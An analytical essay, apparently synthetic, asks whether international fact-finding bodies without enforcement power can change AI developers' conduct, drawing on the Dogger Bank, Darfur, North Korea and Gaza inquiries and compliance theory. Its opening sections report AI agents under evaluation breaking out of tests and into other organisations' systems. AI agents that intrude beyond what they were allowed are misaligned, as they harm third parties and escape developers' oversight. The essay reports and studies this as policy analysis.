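# Can international fact-finding bodies without enforcement power influence AI developers' conduct?

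## What fact-finding bodies are and which powers they lack

International fact-finding bodies establish and report what happened in events that concern more than one country. Most cannot punish anyone or order anyone to change. In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' computers during tests. These breaches made it a practical question whether fact-finding reports can still change the conduct of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In July, agents under evaluation at OpenAI got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Another OpenAI agent breached the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal, and Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, as Fischer and Presta (2026) recount in *AI Goes Off Script*. The EU's AI Office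 opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach as a regional regulator applying EU law, but no international body had authority to investigate. In late November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking states to agree within a year on a framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

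### Six powers

Definitions of "fact-finding" vary. Under the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Fact-finding by the United Nations* (1991), it covers any effort to learn in detail the facts of a dispute or situation that UN organs need for their work on peace and security. Guidance from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), *Commissions of Inquiry and Fact-Finding Missions on International Human Rights* (2015), is narrower. It deals with temporary, non-judicial bodies that investigate alleged violations of human rights law, the law of war or international criminal law and recommend remedies. According to the textbook *International Human Rights*, no clear definition exists, and the work may extend well beyond finding facts to determining who bears responsibility and proposing reforms and reparations. Defined broadly enough to cover all of these, a fact-finding body is one whose job is to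 establish what happened and report it, whether or not it may also name who was responsible.

What a fact-finding body can do depends on which of six separate powers it has: the power to start an inquiry without the consent of the party under investigation, compel evidence, publish its findings, attribute responsibility, make recommendations that someone must answer, and impose penalties.

The UN can start a fact-finding mission fairly easily, because the Security Council, the General Assembly, the Secretary-General, the Human Rights Council and the High Commissioner for Human Rights may each launch one. By 2015 the High Commissioner's office (OHCHR) had supported or fielded close to 50. A UN organ can create a commission despite a government's objection, but under the 1991 Declaration a mission needs the state's prior consent to enter its territory, subject to the UN Charter. A state that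 refuses may choose whether to give its reasons.

UN commissions most obviously lack compulsory access, the legal power to demand documents, records, witnesses or entry. *Designing Commissions of Inquiry With A View Towards Promoting Accountability* (Miller and Schiciano, 2016) lists the lack of subpoena powers (the power to issue binding orders to testify or hand over documents) among the barriers that keep commissions from laying the groundwork for prosecutions. Commissions rely on consent, which the investigated party or its government may refuse, limit or withdraw. Where governments refused, as with the missions on Gaza in 2009 and Syria in 2011, investigators interviewed people in neighbouring countries, invited witnesses abroad and relied more on official statements and public material. In OHCHR's experience, a lack of cooperation has not prevented commissions from reaching conclusions.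 That is less encouraging for AI than for events with many surviving witnesses, because much of the record of what an AI agent did sits in the developer's own logs, and the victim's logs show only the victim's side.

Attribution means naming who was responsible, which is separate from establishing what happened. The 1991 Declaration confines reports to factual findings. Commissions appointed by the Human Rights Council often go further by identifying alleged perpetrators and recommending ways to hold them to account (International Peace Institute, 2017). They use a lower standard of proof than a criminal court. The 2004 commission on Darfur, for instance, looked for reliable material showing that a person "may reasonably be suspected" of involvement in a crime.

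Anyone can make recommendations, but they carry more weight when the recipient has a duty to reply. UN commissions cannot impose that duty. In the United States, the Secretary of Transportation must respond in writing to recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, but can reject them. The NTSB can also subpoena evidence and have it preserved. These powers came up when legal experts called for a new federal agency to investigate AI incidents, as reported in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026). The NTSB cannot fine an airline because it lacks enforcement power, the legal power to penalise a party or order it to change what it does. Regulators and courts hold that power.

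The table shows which powers some typical bodies have, though individual mandates vary. The chemical weapons entry refers to the fact-finding mission of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

| Body | Start without consent | Compel evidence | Publish | Attribute | Require a reply | Penalise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN commission of inquiry | Yes, if a UN organ or senior official appoints it | No | Yes | Often | No | No |
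| Chemical weapons fact-finding mission | Yes, but entry by consent | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Air accident board | Yes | Yes, in its own country | Yes | Causes, not blame | Often, from government | No |
| Scientific panel | Has no investigation to start | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| National regulator | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Access, attribution and enforcement are therefore separate powers. An accident board can compel access but cannot impose penalties. A UN commission may name a general as a suspect without having entered his country. A regulator with enforcement power may still not know what happened. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient, and that OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government about the Medicare portal, in an email to a general public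 inbox. The UN's trade and development agency, UNCTAD, also depended on a notice from OpenAI to learn that activity had targeted its system more than 16,000 times, and it responded by calling for mandatory reporting, according to Arete News' *OpenAI ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N* (2026).

Access to evidence also doesn't guarantee that people will believe a body's findings, and even a finding that everybody believes changes little if nobody with power acts on it. Uptake means that a court, regulator, legislature, investor, insurer or customer acts on a finding. Much of the influence of a body without enforcement power depends on uptake.

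### Investigating an incident and assessing a science

Scientific panels don't fit the table well because they assess what a body of research supports, while investigators establish what happened in a particular event. Investigators work from evidence that was mostly not public beforehand, such as logs, internal messages, interviews or wreckage. The best-known scientific assessment in AI is the International AI Safety Report, in which a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reviews the research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it carries and how well the safeguards work.

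A developer cannot block an assessment by refusing entry, since assessors can work from published research. It also has less to fear from an assessment than from an investigation, because an assessment's conclusions concern the whole field and no company has to explain a particular decision. An investigation can leave a company having to explain one, but only if the investigators gain access.

The distinction between investigators and scientific panels is not always clear. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in August 2025, devoted its first thematic brief to the Hugging Face breach. In a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the United Nations described the brief as an assessment that set the incident against wider research. The panel took up a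 specific incident, as an investigator would, but had only a scientific panel's powers.

Some governments want an institution with a broader role. On the day the brief came out, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must stay under human direction and control. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, Guterres noted a call for states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. Verification would need some form of access. The proposed functions do not include investigating incidents. It is also unsettled who would have the power to enforce any rules, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

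### The Dogger Bank inquiry of 1904–05

International inquiry by consent is much older than the UN, and the first well-known case ended with a great power paying damages that no one could have forced it to pay. The Hague Conference of 1899 established the procedure in Articles 9 to 14 of the *Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes*. The signatories recommended that states which disagreed about facts set up an international commission of inquiry, but only for disputes "involving neither honour nor vital interests". The parties had to create each commission by special agreement, which also set the facts it would examine and the extent of its powers. They undertook to supply evidence only as fully as they thought possible. The report was limited to a statement of facts, and the parties kept "entire freedom" as to its effect.

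Five years later Britain and Russia had a dispute that did touch their honour. On the night of 21–22 October 1904 a Russian fleet was crossing the North Sea on its way to the war with Japan. A transport ship that had fallen behind reported by wireless that torpedo boats were attacking it from all sides. Hours later, lookouts on the flagship thought they saw a torpedo boat near some thirty British trawlers on the Dogger Bank fishing ground. The Russian ships fired for ten to twelve minutes. They killed two fishermen, wounded six, sank one trawler, damaged five more and hit one of their own cruisers.

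For a while war looked likely. *The Dogger Bank Incident*, a popular history by British Sea Fishing, describes protests in Trafalgar Square and British warships shadowing the Russians, until Russia ordered the fleet into the Spanish port of Vigo and put ashore the officers it thought responsible. France then suggested the Hague procedure "to prevent serious results", according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case*, and both governments accepted.

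Britain and Russia settled the terms in advance in the *Declaration Between the United Kingdom and Russia* (1904), signed on 25 November. Britain, Russia, France and the United States would each supply a senior naval officer. These four would choose a fifth, or the Emperor of Austria would name him if they could not agree. The five would decide by majority, so neither side had a veto, and the two governments would split the commission's costs. The terms on access were similar to the Convention's, with each government providing what it found possible. The Convention limited commissions to a statement of facts, but Britain and Russia also asked this one to report where responsibility lay and what degree of blame attached to their subjects.

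The commission reported on 26 February 1905, three months after the agreement. The American ambassador in London sent the text to Washington (Choate (1905), in *Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State*). All five commissioners agreed that the trawlers had committed no hostile act. A majority found that there had been no torpedo boats among the trawlers or anywhere near, that opening fire was not justifiable, and that the Russian admiral, Rojdestvensky, was responsible. The Russian commissioner dissented, maintaining that suspicious vessels had provoked the fire. The commissioners lacked the information to determine why the Russian ships had kept firing to port, and a majority could not establish what the ships had been aiming at.

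Much of the report was still favourable to Russia. The commissioners agreed unanimously that the admiral had done everything he could to keep his ships from firing on boats they had recognised as trawlers. They ended by declaring that their findings did not discredit the military qualities or humanity of the admiral or his men. A New Zealand newspaper, in *The Dogger Bank Verdict* (1905), called the report a fair attempt to "split the difference". The British government put the report before the House of Commons the day after it appeared, as Hansard (1905) records. Russia accepted the outcome and paid Britain about $300,000.

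The Convention did not oblige Russia to pay. The most likely explanation for why it did is that both governments already wanted a way out of the dispute before the commission met. Russia was fighting Japan and had little to gain from a second war. It had also agreed to let a majority of foreign admirals judge one of its own, which it probably would not have done if it planned to reject the result. Britain wanted redress, and an inquiry offered a way to get it without a naval war. The commission gave both governments an answer on the torpedo boats that did not come from the opposing side, in wording that the Russian government could accept without disgracing its navy. It is harder to judge how much the finding itself added, because Russia might well have paid something in a negotiated settlement.

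States seldom used this procedure again. WorldCourts' *International Commissions of Inquiry* database lists only five reports between 1905 and 1962, all about incidents involving ships.

Unlike imperial Russia, an AI developer has no sovereign right to keep investigators out, so its home government could in principle compel it to cooperate. But a developer is also not a party to agreements between states. If an AI agent being tested in one country hacks into a ministry in another, an inquiry on the Hague model would require both governments' agreement, and the company would hold most of the evidence without being a party to that agreement.

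### What would count as influence on a developer

The uncertainty about Russia's payment applies even more to companies. Here, a finding influences a developer if it leads the company to make a decision it would not otherwise have made. The company might delay a model, cut its agents off from the internet during tests, let outside examiners in or report incidents sooner. A statement of concern or an apology is not enough. Fischer and Presta note that OpenAI apologised to Australia and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation. How quickly OpenAI informs the next affected government will show whether its conduct has changed.

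Influence is hard to establish because nobody can observe what a company would have done without the finding, and serious incidents create many pressures at once. The UN Panel's brief came out on 21 September 2026. Eight days later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord committing them to controls and audits. This timing fits equally well whether the brief had some effect, the companies were responding to the breaches themselves, the press or the White House, or they had settled on the measures before the brief was published.

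Timing can also hide a fact-finding body's influence. A company that expects an inquiry may fix the problem before investigators arrive, so their findings will seem to have changed nothing. The company's own account does not settle whether the inquiry prompted the fix, because executives have reasons to credit their own diligence when speaking to investors and their responsiveness when speaking to regulators.

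Better evidence would be an internal plan that the company made before the finding and then abandoned, or a change that matches an unusual recommendation too closely for coincidence. A comparison with similar companies that the investigators did not name would also help. Such evidence is scarce for AI developers because their plans are private and there are few companies to compare. Influence is also harder to attribute when a regulator reads a finding and orders a developer to change its testing. The order is then the immediate cause, and the fact-finding body deserves credit only to the extent that the regulator would not have acted without it.

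## How a finding without force could change a company's conduct

A finding can affect a company without a regulator's order. Customers, employees, investors and insurers have no legal power over a developer, but they can make it worse off by acting on the finding. Governments can use the finding as a shared set of facts to agree on a response, and the company's own engineers may learn something from it. A developer that expects an inquiry might also become more careful before anyone publishes a finding. These routes depend on different audiences, and a report that convinces one may not convince the others.

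### Five routes and their audiences

Most people who call for an inquiry probably expect it to work through the developer's reputation. A developer will lose customers over a finding only if they hear of it, believe it, conclude that they are at greater risk than they thought, and have a better developer to switch to. In AI, the last condition is often the hardest to meet. A bank that lets AI agents work inside its systems has good reason to care whether a developer's agents have escaped from a test. But if it considers leaving OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, it will find that Google's Gemini also hacked three companies during a test. Exposure reduces a company's sales mainly when customers conclude that the company is worse than its competitors, and an inquiry into a single developer doesn't let them make that comparison.

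Employees can resign, which would hurt a developer that competes for a small number of specialists, but many employees will have known about an incident before outsiders did. Investors are likely to react more to lost sales, lawsuits or a delayed product than to the harm itself. Insurers need the most detail because they have to price the risk of another incident. A report that explains how an agent got out and which other systems have the same weakness is much more useful to them than one that only assigns blame, because they can use it to raise the premium or refuse to cover a particular practice.

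People without influence over a company can also look for someone who has it. The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described this strategy as a boomerang in *Activists beyond Borders* (1998). According to the summary in E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar*, local activists blocked by a government turn to international campaign groups, which rally foreign governments or international institutions to press whoever is blocking them. If an AI agent attacked an agency's computers, the agency could similarly take a report to governments in the developer's main markets. The pressure works only if someone applying it controls something the developer wants, such as a public contract or permission to sell.

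Schoner's *Naming and Shaming in UN Treaty Bodies* (2023) argues that even unenforceable rulings by UN human rights bodies may improve a government's conduct if civil society groups publicise them. Courts and regulators have legal power over a developer, and a fact-finding body's report can give a regulator a reason to open a case and a list of questions to ask. It can also help a lawyer suing the developer work out which documents to demand. But the regulator needs a law that the company may have broken, and it will usually have to establish the facts again under its own rules of evidence.

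Some parties will act only if others do, and a shared account of events can help them coordinate. Much of the theory of international institutions starts from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating in any one round but both do better over time if neither cheats. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai explains that in this model, institutions provide information on who has complied, so that the others can retaliate against cheaters or stop trusting them. Dai adds that scholars have made little effort to specify how institutions supply this information. In AI, governments and competing developers would be the ones using it. A developer might accept slower and safer testing if it could be sure its competitors were doing the same. Regulators who each hesitate to take on a large company alone may act once they have the same facts.

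A company can act on what it learns from a finding only if it has engineers who can change how tests run and managers who will let them. The developer that caused an incident already holds most of the logs, so it may learn little from an inquiry beyond what the victims saw, but its competitors have more to learn. If findings change conduct mainly through learning, some of the clearest changes should appear at companies the investigators never examined.

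A developer that expects an investigation can become more cautious before any finding is published. Trade policy offers a parallel. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main postwar trade treaty, barred the United States from imposing import quotas. When American steelmakers pressed the Nixon administration for protection, private Japanese producers agreed to limit their US sales. The United States imposed no official quota, but as Chayes and Chayes (1993) point out in *On Compliance*, the producers might well have expected something similar if they had not "volunteered". An AI developer would likewise have reason to tighten its testing if it thought an inquiry might lead to a stricter rule. But the Japanese producers were dealing with a government that could restrict their sales, whereas an international fact-finding body would have to rely on someone else to make that threat.

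### Inability or choice

Whether pressure is the right tool depends on why companies fall short. Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former under-secretary of the US Air Force, argued that states seldom break treaties on purpose. They presented this as a working assumption, because nobody can count all the occasions on which states keep or break their word. They found it plausible partly because reassessing every obligation takes a lot of work, so governments mostly follow the established rule. States also negotiate treaties to suit their interests. Officials feel obliged to obey the law, and any official who wants an outright violation has to win over colleagues. If a developer turned a finding into a routine procedure, the same inertia would favour safety.

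When states fail to comply with a treaty, Chayes and Chayes usually blame ambiguous language, a lack of means, or the time that social and economic changes take. The natural remedies are clearer rules, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each party is doing. Lack of means matters especially when a treaty aims to change what private actors do. A treaty on sulphur dioxide binds governments, but the gas comes from power stations and cars. A government may pass the required law but lack the scientists, officials and money to make it work. An agreement on AI would face the same difficulty, since few governments have staff who could check how a developer tests its agents.

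Ambiguity in a rule also lets an organisation judge its own compliance. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to develop missile defences in space, but the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited testing their components. The Defense Department set up a legal unit that checked each proposed test against detailed internal rules and concluded that the items could not work as components. According to Chayes and Chayes, the unit applied its rules conscientiously. But the rules were secret, no Soviet lawyer had approved them, and the United States would probably not have accepted Soviet tests on the same basis. Outsiders will find it just as hard to believe a developer that checks itself against its own definition of a safe test, even if the developer is just as sincere.

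Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states mostly comply with treaties but disputed what follows. They imagined a school board member who counts mistakes at concerts. She finds that an orchestra with 75 percent fewer rehearsals makes no more mistakes than one in a neighbouring district, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, which is easier to play. States likewise tend to sign treaties they can keep without much effort. Downs and colleagues therefore judged an agreement by its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They considered the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals shallow by this measure, partly because most of the emission cuts came before ratification.

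Deeper agreements need larger punishments because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperating. In one worked example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent, agree to reduce them, and punish cheating by suspending the agreement for a time. A two-period suspension is enough to protect a 5 percent cut, but even a permanent one cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 percent.

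Both camps cite oil tankers as evidence for their view. From 1954 to 1978 an international agreement limited how much oil the ships could discharge at sea, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit or more. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate ballast tanks, and almost every owner installed them despite the expense. Scholars close to Chayes and Chayes treat this as a success for transparency, since an inspector can check a ship's equipment far more easily than its discharges. Downs and colleagues agree that transparency was critical, but they think it mattered because of the reaction it provoked. They point out that ports could now detain or turn away a ship that lacked the right certificate, and that a day's detention cost the operator about $20,000.

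Chayes and Chayes report that the missile treaty allowed certain radars only on the periphery of a country's territory, but the Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from its border. The United States did not react. Some observers thought that this contributed to the Soviet decision to put a later radar at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Similarly, if investigators expose a dubious AI test and nobody responds, the exposure could make matters worse by leading other developers to conclude that such tests are acceptable.

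The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Downs and colleagues suspect that the most effective enforcement is decentralised. Regulators, ports or insurers could therefore act on someone else's finding. Downs and colleagues also concede that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for compliance than all dispute resolution and enforcement combined. A cheap and reliable way to contain AI agents might therefore change developers' conduct more than any report.

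### An illustrative cost model

A simple model shows how access, belief and uptake combine. It is only an illustration, with made-up figures. Suppose that a developer can prevent an incident by taking a precaution that costs C. If it cares only about money, it will take the precaution when

q × a × (R + u × S) > C

where q is the chance that investigators find the facts, a is the chance that people believe the finding, R is the reputational loss, u is the chance of uptake by someone who can penalise the company, and S is the size of the penalty.

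Suppose investigators have a 50% chance of finding the facts (q = 0.5) and, if they do, a 60% chance of being believed (a = 0.6). A believed finding would cost the developer $200 million in lost reputation (R) and carry a 10% chance (u = 0.1) of a $1 billion penalty (S), for an expected loss of $300 million. The chance that the facts are both found and believed is 30%, so a developer that does nothing expects to lose $90 million, and a $60 million precaution is worth it. If q falls to 0.2, the expected loss is only $36 million, and the developer saves money by taking the risk. The precaution breaks even when q is one in three.

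Reputation alone would not quite be enough, because without the prospect of a penalty the expected loss at the original odds is exactly $60 million, which leaves the developer indifferent. A more active regulator cannot easily make up for poor access. At a q of 0.2, the chance of uptake would have to rise from 10 percent to more than 30 percent before the precaution paid. The model also reproduces the argument about depth, since a delay costing $500 million would require a penalty of almost $15 billion at the original odds.

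The developer could instead make the facts harder to find. Suppose it can lower q from 0.5 to 0.2 by keeping fewer logs. Its expected loss is then $36 million, so if concealment costs less than $24 million, the total is less than the cost of the precaution. The prospect of an inquiry could therefore encourage secrecy unless someone can make companies preserve evidence.

The model assumes the incident is certain without the precaution. If the chance were one in three, the $90 million would shrink to $30 million and the precaution would cost more than it saved. The model also assumes that managers calculate this way, which Chayes and Chayes would doubt for most decisions, and it leaves out any concern managers have for the people their agents might harm.

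### Why independent evidence matters

The chance that people believe a finding depends partly on how the investigators got their evidence. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief in the light of new evidence, makes this precise. Imagine an insurer that thinks it equally likely that a developer was or was not at fault, a starting belief of 0.5. An independent body investigates. Bodies of this kind report fault in 80 percent of cases where the company really was at fault and in 10 percent of cases where it was not. If the body blames the company, the insurer should now put the chance of fault at

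(0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.89

If the body clears the company, the same rule gives 0.18.

A body that depends on the company for material will miss more faults, because the company chooses what to hand over. Suppose the body reports fault in only 30 percent of cases where the company was at fault, and still in 10 percent of cases where it was not. The table gives the results, and also includes a hostile body that is quick to blame the company whether or not it was at fault.

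| Investigating body | Reports fault when the company was at fault | Reports fault when it was not | Belief in fault after blame | Belief in fault after clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80% | 10% | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| Dependent on company material | 30% | 10% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Hostile | 80% | 60% | 0.57 | 0.33 |

Investigators' dependence on a company weakens their finding most when it clears the company. An insurer who put the probability of wrongdoing at 0.5 before such a finding lowers it only to 0.44, so the company gains almost nothing. A developer that has done nothing wrong therefore has a selfish reason to open its logs to independent investigators.

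Blame from a dependent body is still evidence of fault, since the body found fault even in material that the company had selected. But if the insurer withdraws cover only when it is at least 80 percent sure of fault, it will act on the independent body's report and not on the dependent body's. If an audience trusts the company and initially puts the chance of fault at 20 percent, blame from the independent body raises that to 67 percent, while blame from the dependent body raises it to only 43 percent.

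All this assumes that the audience knows how reliable each body is. In a real dispute people argue about that, and a company that wants to discredit a report will try to persuade the audience that the investigators belong in the bottom row of the table.

### When exposure provokes defiance

So far in this section, blame has always harmed the company, but it can also help the accused. Terman (2023), in *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, studied pressure on governments over human rights and concluded that it often fails and sometimes leads to worse conduct. In an interview with CISAC, a Stanford research centre (*State shaming often ineffective*), she explained that the result depends on the relationship between the two sides, because governments give way to criticism to keep relationships they value. Criticism works best when the target is a strong ally of the critic and shares the norm at issue.

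Keen (2025), in a review of Terman's *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, describes several disadvantages a rival has when it criticizes a country. The rival may have little leverage over the target, its motives look suspect, and the target's leaders can win support at home by denouncing it. One of the book's examples is Uganda's 2014 law against homosexuality, which the United States had threatened to answer with sanctions. The Ugandan journalist Andrew Mwenda thought President Museveni signed the law because the threat was public. Terman argues that global criticism of stoning in Iran led officials there to defend it as essential to the country's religious authenticity and political autonomy. Similarly, American survey respondents largely approved of international human rights criticism until it was aimed at the United States.

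Rivals nevertheless criticise each other more often and more harshly than friends do, because they have less to lose and more to gain, according to an essay in Public Seminar. Terman also found that when states review one another's human rights records at the UN, adversaries are more likely to raise the sensitive issues that undermine a government's legitimacy. Much of the criticism a government hears therefore comes from those least likely to change its mind. Snyder (2019), in *Backlash against human rights shaming*, similarly expects anger and resistance when outsiders appear to condemn local practices.

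Keen largely agrees with Terman but warns against concluding that silence is better. Reluctance to criticise Sudan was deeply damaging during the famine of the late 1980s, and public exposure eventually helped to end it. The exposure also led Sudan to move away from its Western allies, who lost leverage that they have not regained.

An AI company can't rally voters against a critical report, but its home government can. If an inquiry dominated by Chinese experts blamed an American developer, or the reverse, the developer's government might treat the report as an attack on a national industry. Its regulators would then be less inclined to act on the report, and domestic customers would be less likely to believe it. In the cost model, halving the chance that the finding is believed, from 0.6 to 0.3, cuts the expected loss from $90 million to $45 million, so the $60 million precaution is no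 longer worth its cost. Customers in other countries have less reason to defend the developer, so a company with large foreign sales has more to lose from defying the finding than one that sells mainly at home.

Terman's other condition, a shared norm, seems more likely to be met. Hardly anyone in the industry defends letting agents break into other people's computers, and OpenAI apologised to Australia over the Medicare portal. A developer may accept the norm and still reject the critic, so the choice of investigators matters, as it did in the Dogger Bank inquiry.

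### What the theories predict for AI developers

Suppose an inquiry makes two recommendations to AI developers. The first, which is easy to adopt, is to keep a copy of agents' logs where the agents cannot alter it. The second is to keep agents off the internet while testing the agents' hacking ability, which would delay each new model by several months. Chayes and Chayes's position implies that developers will adopt both once they understand what to do and have the skills, though less capable companies will take longer. Downs and colleagues' reasoning implies that nearly all developers will protect their logs but very few will accept the delay, unless somebody can make the consequences of refusing worse. Keck and Sikkink's theory implies that developers will act first where critics have persuaded a government the developers depend on. If Terman is right, developers will be more likely to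 adopt the recommendations if they come from a body that the developer's home country trusts, and the recommendations may backfire if they come from a rival of that country.

Theory alone cannot supply the figures for the cost model or establish why a particular developer fell short. An honest mistake in setting up a test and a decision to skip a check can leave the same traces in the logs, so investigators may need internal messages to tell them apart. These theories are also mostly about states. A company should be easier to influence than a state because it can lose customers to a competitor and has to obey its home government. But that government may also protect it, and investors may reward it for releasing a model early.

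Chayes and Chayes and their critics both expect companies to adopt recommendations that are easy to follow, so only developers' response to demanding ones can test their disagreement. A fact-finding body that wants a good record has an incentive to recommend mostly what developers already plan to do, and a high acceptance rate would then be weak evidence that it had influenced them.

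## Commissions of inquiry into governments

UN commissions that investigate atrocities ask governments to stop abuses that often help keep them in power, and to put their own generals and officials on trial. The governments concerned rejected most of what the commissions on Darfur, North Korea, Gaza and Myanmar found, so whatever effect the reports had came mainly from others using them.

### Darfur: a referral within ten weeks

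In 2003 rebels in Darfur, in western Sudan, took up arms against the government, which responded with air raids and attacks on villages by allied militias known as the Janjaweed. In September 2004 the Security Council asked the Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, to appoint a commission to investigate the violations, determine whether they included genocide, and identify the perpetrators. Annan chose five members, led by the Italian judge Antonio Cassese, and gave them three months. Sudan let them in, and they visited twice.

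The commission delivered its report on 25 January 2005. It found that government forces and the Janjaweed had killed civilians, raped women and destroyed villages on a scale that might amount to crimes against humanity. It also found that the government had not pursued a policy of genocide. The commissioners gave Annan a sealed list of 51 suspects, including senior officials, militia members, rebels and three officers of a foreign army.

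The commissioners recommended that the Security Council refer Darfur to the International Criminal Court (ICC), the permanent court that tries individuals for war crimes and crimes against humanity, and explained why they preferred it to a new tribunal. The United States opposed the ICC and wanted a new tribunal in Tanzania. On 31 March 2005, 65 days after the report, the Council referred Darfur to the ICC in Resolution 1593, by eleven votes to none. The United States abstained after securing an exemption for personnel from countries, other than Sudan, that had not joined the court.

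The Council had asked for the inquiry, and the United States had already called the killings genocide, so some kind of prosecution was likely anyway. The commission's greatest influence was probably on the choice of court. It recommended an option that a member with a veto disliked, and the Council adopted it.

Sudan's conduct changed much less. The government had cooperated with the commission but refused to cooperate with the court, which has no police of its own. ICC judges issued a warrant for President Omar al-Bashir in 2009 and added genocide charges in 2010, going further than the commission had. He stayed in office until the army removed him in 2019. The court did not convict anyone over Darfur until October 2025, more than twenty years after the commission began work, when it found the militia leader Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman guilty.

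### North Korea: no entry and no referral

The Human Rights Council set up the North Korea commission in March 2013 to investigate prison camps, torture, hunger, abductions and other abuses, and to consider whether they amounted to crimes against humanity. Michael Kirby, a retired Australian judge, chaired the three-member commission. North Korea refused it entry, and China turned down its request to visit the border region. The commission instead held public hearings in Seoul, Tokyo, London and Washington, where more than 80 witnesses testified, and interviewed over 240 more people in confidence.

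In February 2014, Michael Kirby's UN commission on North Korea reported crimes against humanity under policies set at the highest level of the state. It said the state "does not have any parallel in the contemporary world" and estimated that its camps held between 80,000 and 120,000 political prisoners. Kirby warned Kim Jong Un in a letter that he might bear personal responsibility for the crimes. Like Cassese's commission on Darfur, Kirby's recommended that the Security Council refer the country to the ICC.

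In December 2014 the General Assembly voted by 116 to 20 to encourage the Security Council to consider a referral. The Council put North Korea's human rights record on its agenda a few days later, against the votes of China and Russia, which could not veto a procedural decision. They could have vetoed a referral, and the Council never voted on one. The UN human rights office did carry out a smaller recommendation from the commission, opening a field office in Seoul in June 2015 to keep collecting evidence.

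North Korea's behaviour suggests that it cared about the threat of prosecution. In October 2014 its diplomats offered to let the UN's special rapporteur on the country visit for the first time if the sponsors of a draft General Assembly resolution removed its references to the ICC. The sponsors kept the references, and North Korea withdrew the offer. In 2017 it admitted a different UN expert to look at the rights of disabled people, a subject far less dangerous to the leadership. Conditions for most people did not improve. In September 2025 the UN human rights office reviewed the decade since the commission and found that the state had tightened its control further.

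Relying on people who had escaped also exposed the commission to attack. In January 2015 Shin Dong-hyuk, its best-known witness, admitted that parts of his life story were inaccurate. North Korea claimed that this invalidated the whole report. Kirby replied that Shin was one witness among hundreds. He could say this because the commission had looked for the same pattern in many accounts, but satellite images and escapees' testimony could not replace seeing a camp.

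### Gaza: a dispute over what the mission had found

The war in Gaza between December 2008 and January 2009 killed about 1,400 Palestinians and 13 Israelis. The Human Rights Council first asked for a mission to investigate violations by Israel alone. Richard Goldstone, a South African judge who had been chief prosecutor at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, agreed to lead it only after the Council's president widened the mandate to cover all parties. Israel still refused to cooperate. It objected to the original resolution and to one of the mission's members, Christine Chinkin, who during the war had signed a newspaper letter calling Israel's bombardment a war crime.

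The mission entered Gaza through Egypt, examined 36 incidents there and conducted 188 interviews. In its report, published in September 2009, it accused both Israel and Palestinian armed groups of war crimes and possibly crimes against humanity. The most damaging finding was that Israeli forces had deliberately attacked civilians in several incidents. The mission recommended that the Security Council give both sides six months to conduct credible investigations and refer the situation to the ICC if they did not. The General Assembly endorsed the call for investigations by 114 votes to 18, but the Security Council did not act.

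In April 2011, Goldstone partly retreated from his report, writing in the *Washington Post* that it "would have been a different document" if he had known earlier what he had since learned. He said Israeli military investigations indicated that Israel had not intentionally targeted civilians as a matter of policy, and he regretted that Israel had withheld its evidence from the mission. Two weeks later, the other three members replied that nothing had emerged to change their findings, and they refused to alter the report.

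Outsiders could not easily decide who was right. The mission could establish on the ground that a shell had hit a house and that the people inside were civilians, but its conclusions about intent depended more on orders, drone footage and radio traffic, which only Israel had. Israel weakened those conclusions by refusing access, and later benefited from their weakness.

Israel did change some of its practices. By 2011 its military had looked into more than 400 allegations of misconduct, though it prosecuted only a handful of soldiers. In July 2010 Israel reported new orders on protecting civilians, limits on white phosphorus, and officers in combat units to advise on humanitarian matters. The mission's report was one of several sources of pressure, along with Israeli human rights groups, foreign governments and the army's own reviews. Israel also paid the UN $10.5 million in January 2010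 for damage to UN buildings, after an internal UN board blamed it for most of nine incidents. Israel had cooperated with the board but rejected its conclusions. The board's remit was much narrower than Goldstone's, and it dealt with a loss that money could settle, as in the Dogger Bank case.

### Myanmar: from a UN report to a court judgment

The Human Rights Council established its fact-finding mission on Myanmar in March 2017, after an army operation against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Rakhine State. The mission already existed when the army launched a far larger campaign on 25 August, and more than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. The ongoing investigation did not deter the generals, although the theory of anticipation might have predicted that it would.

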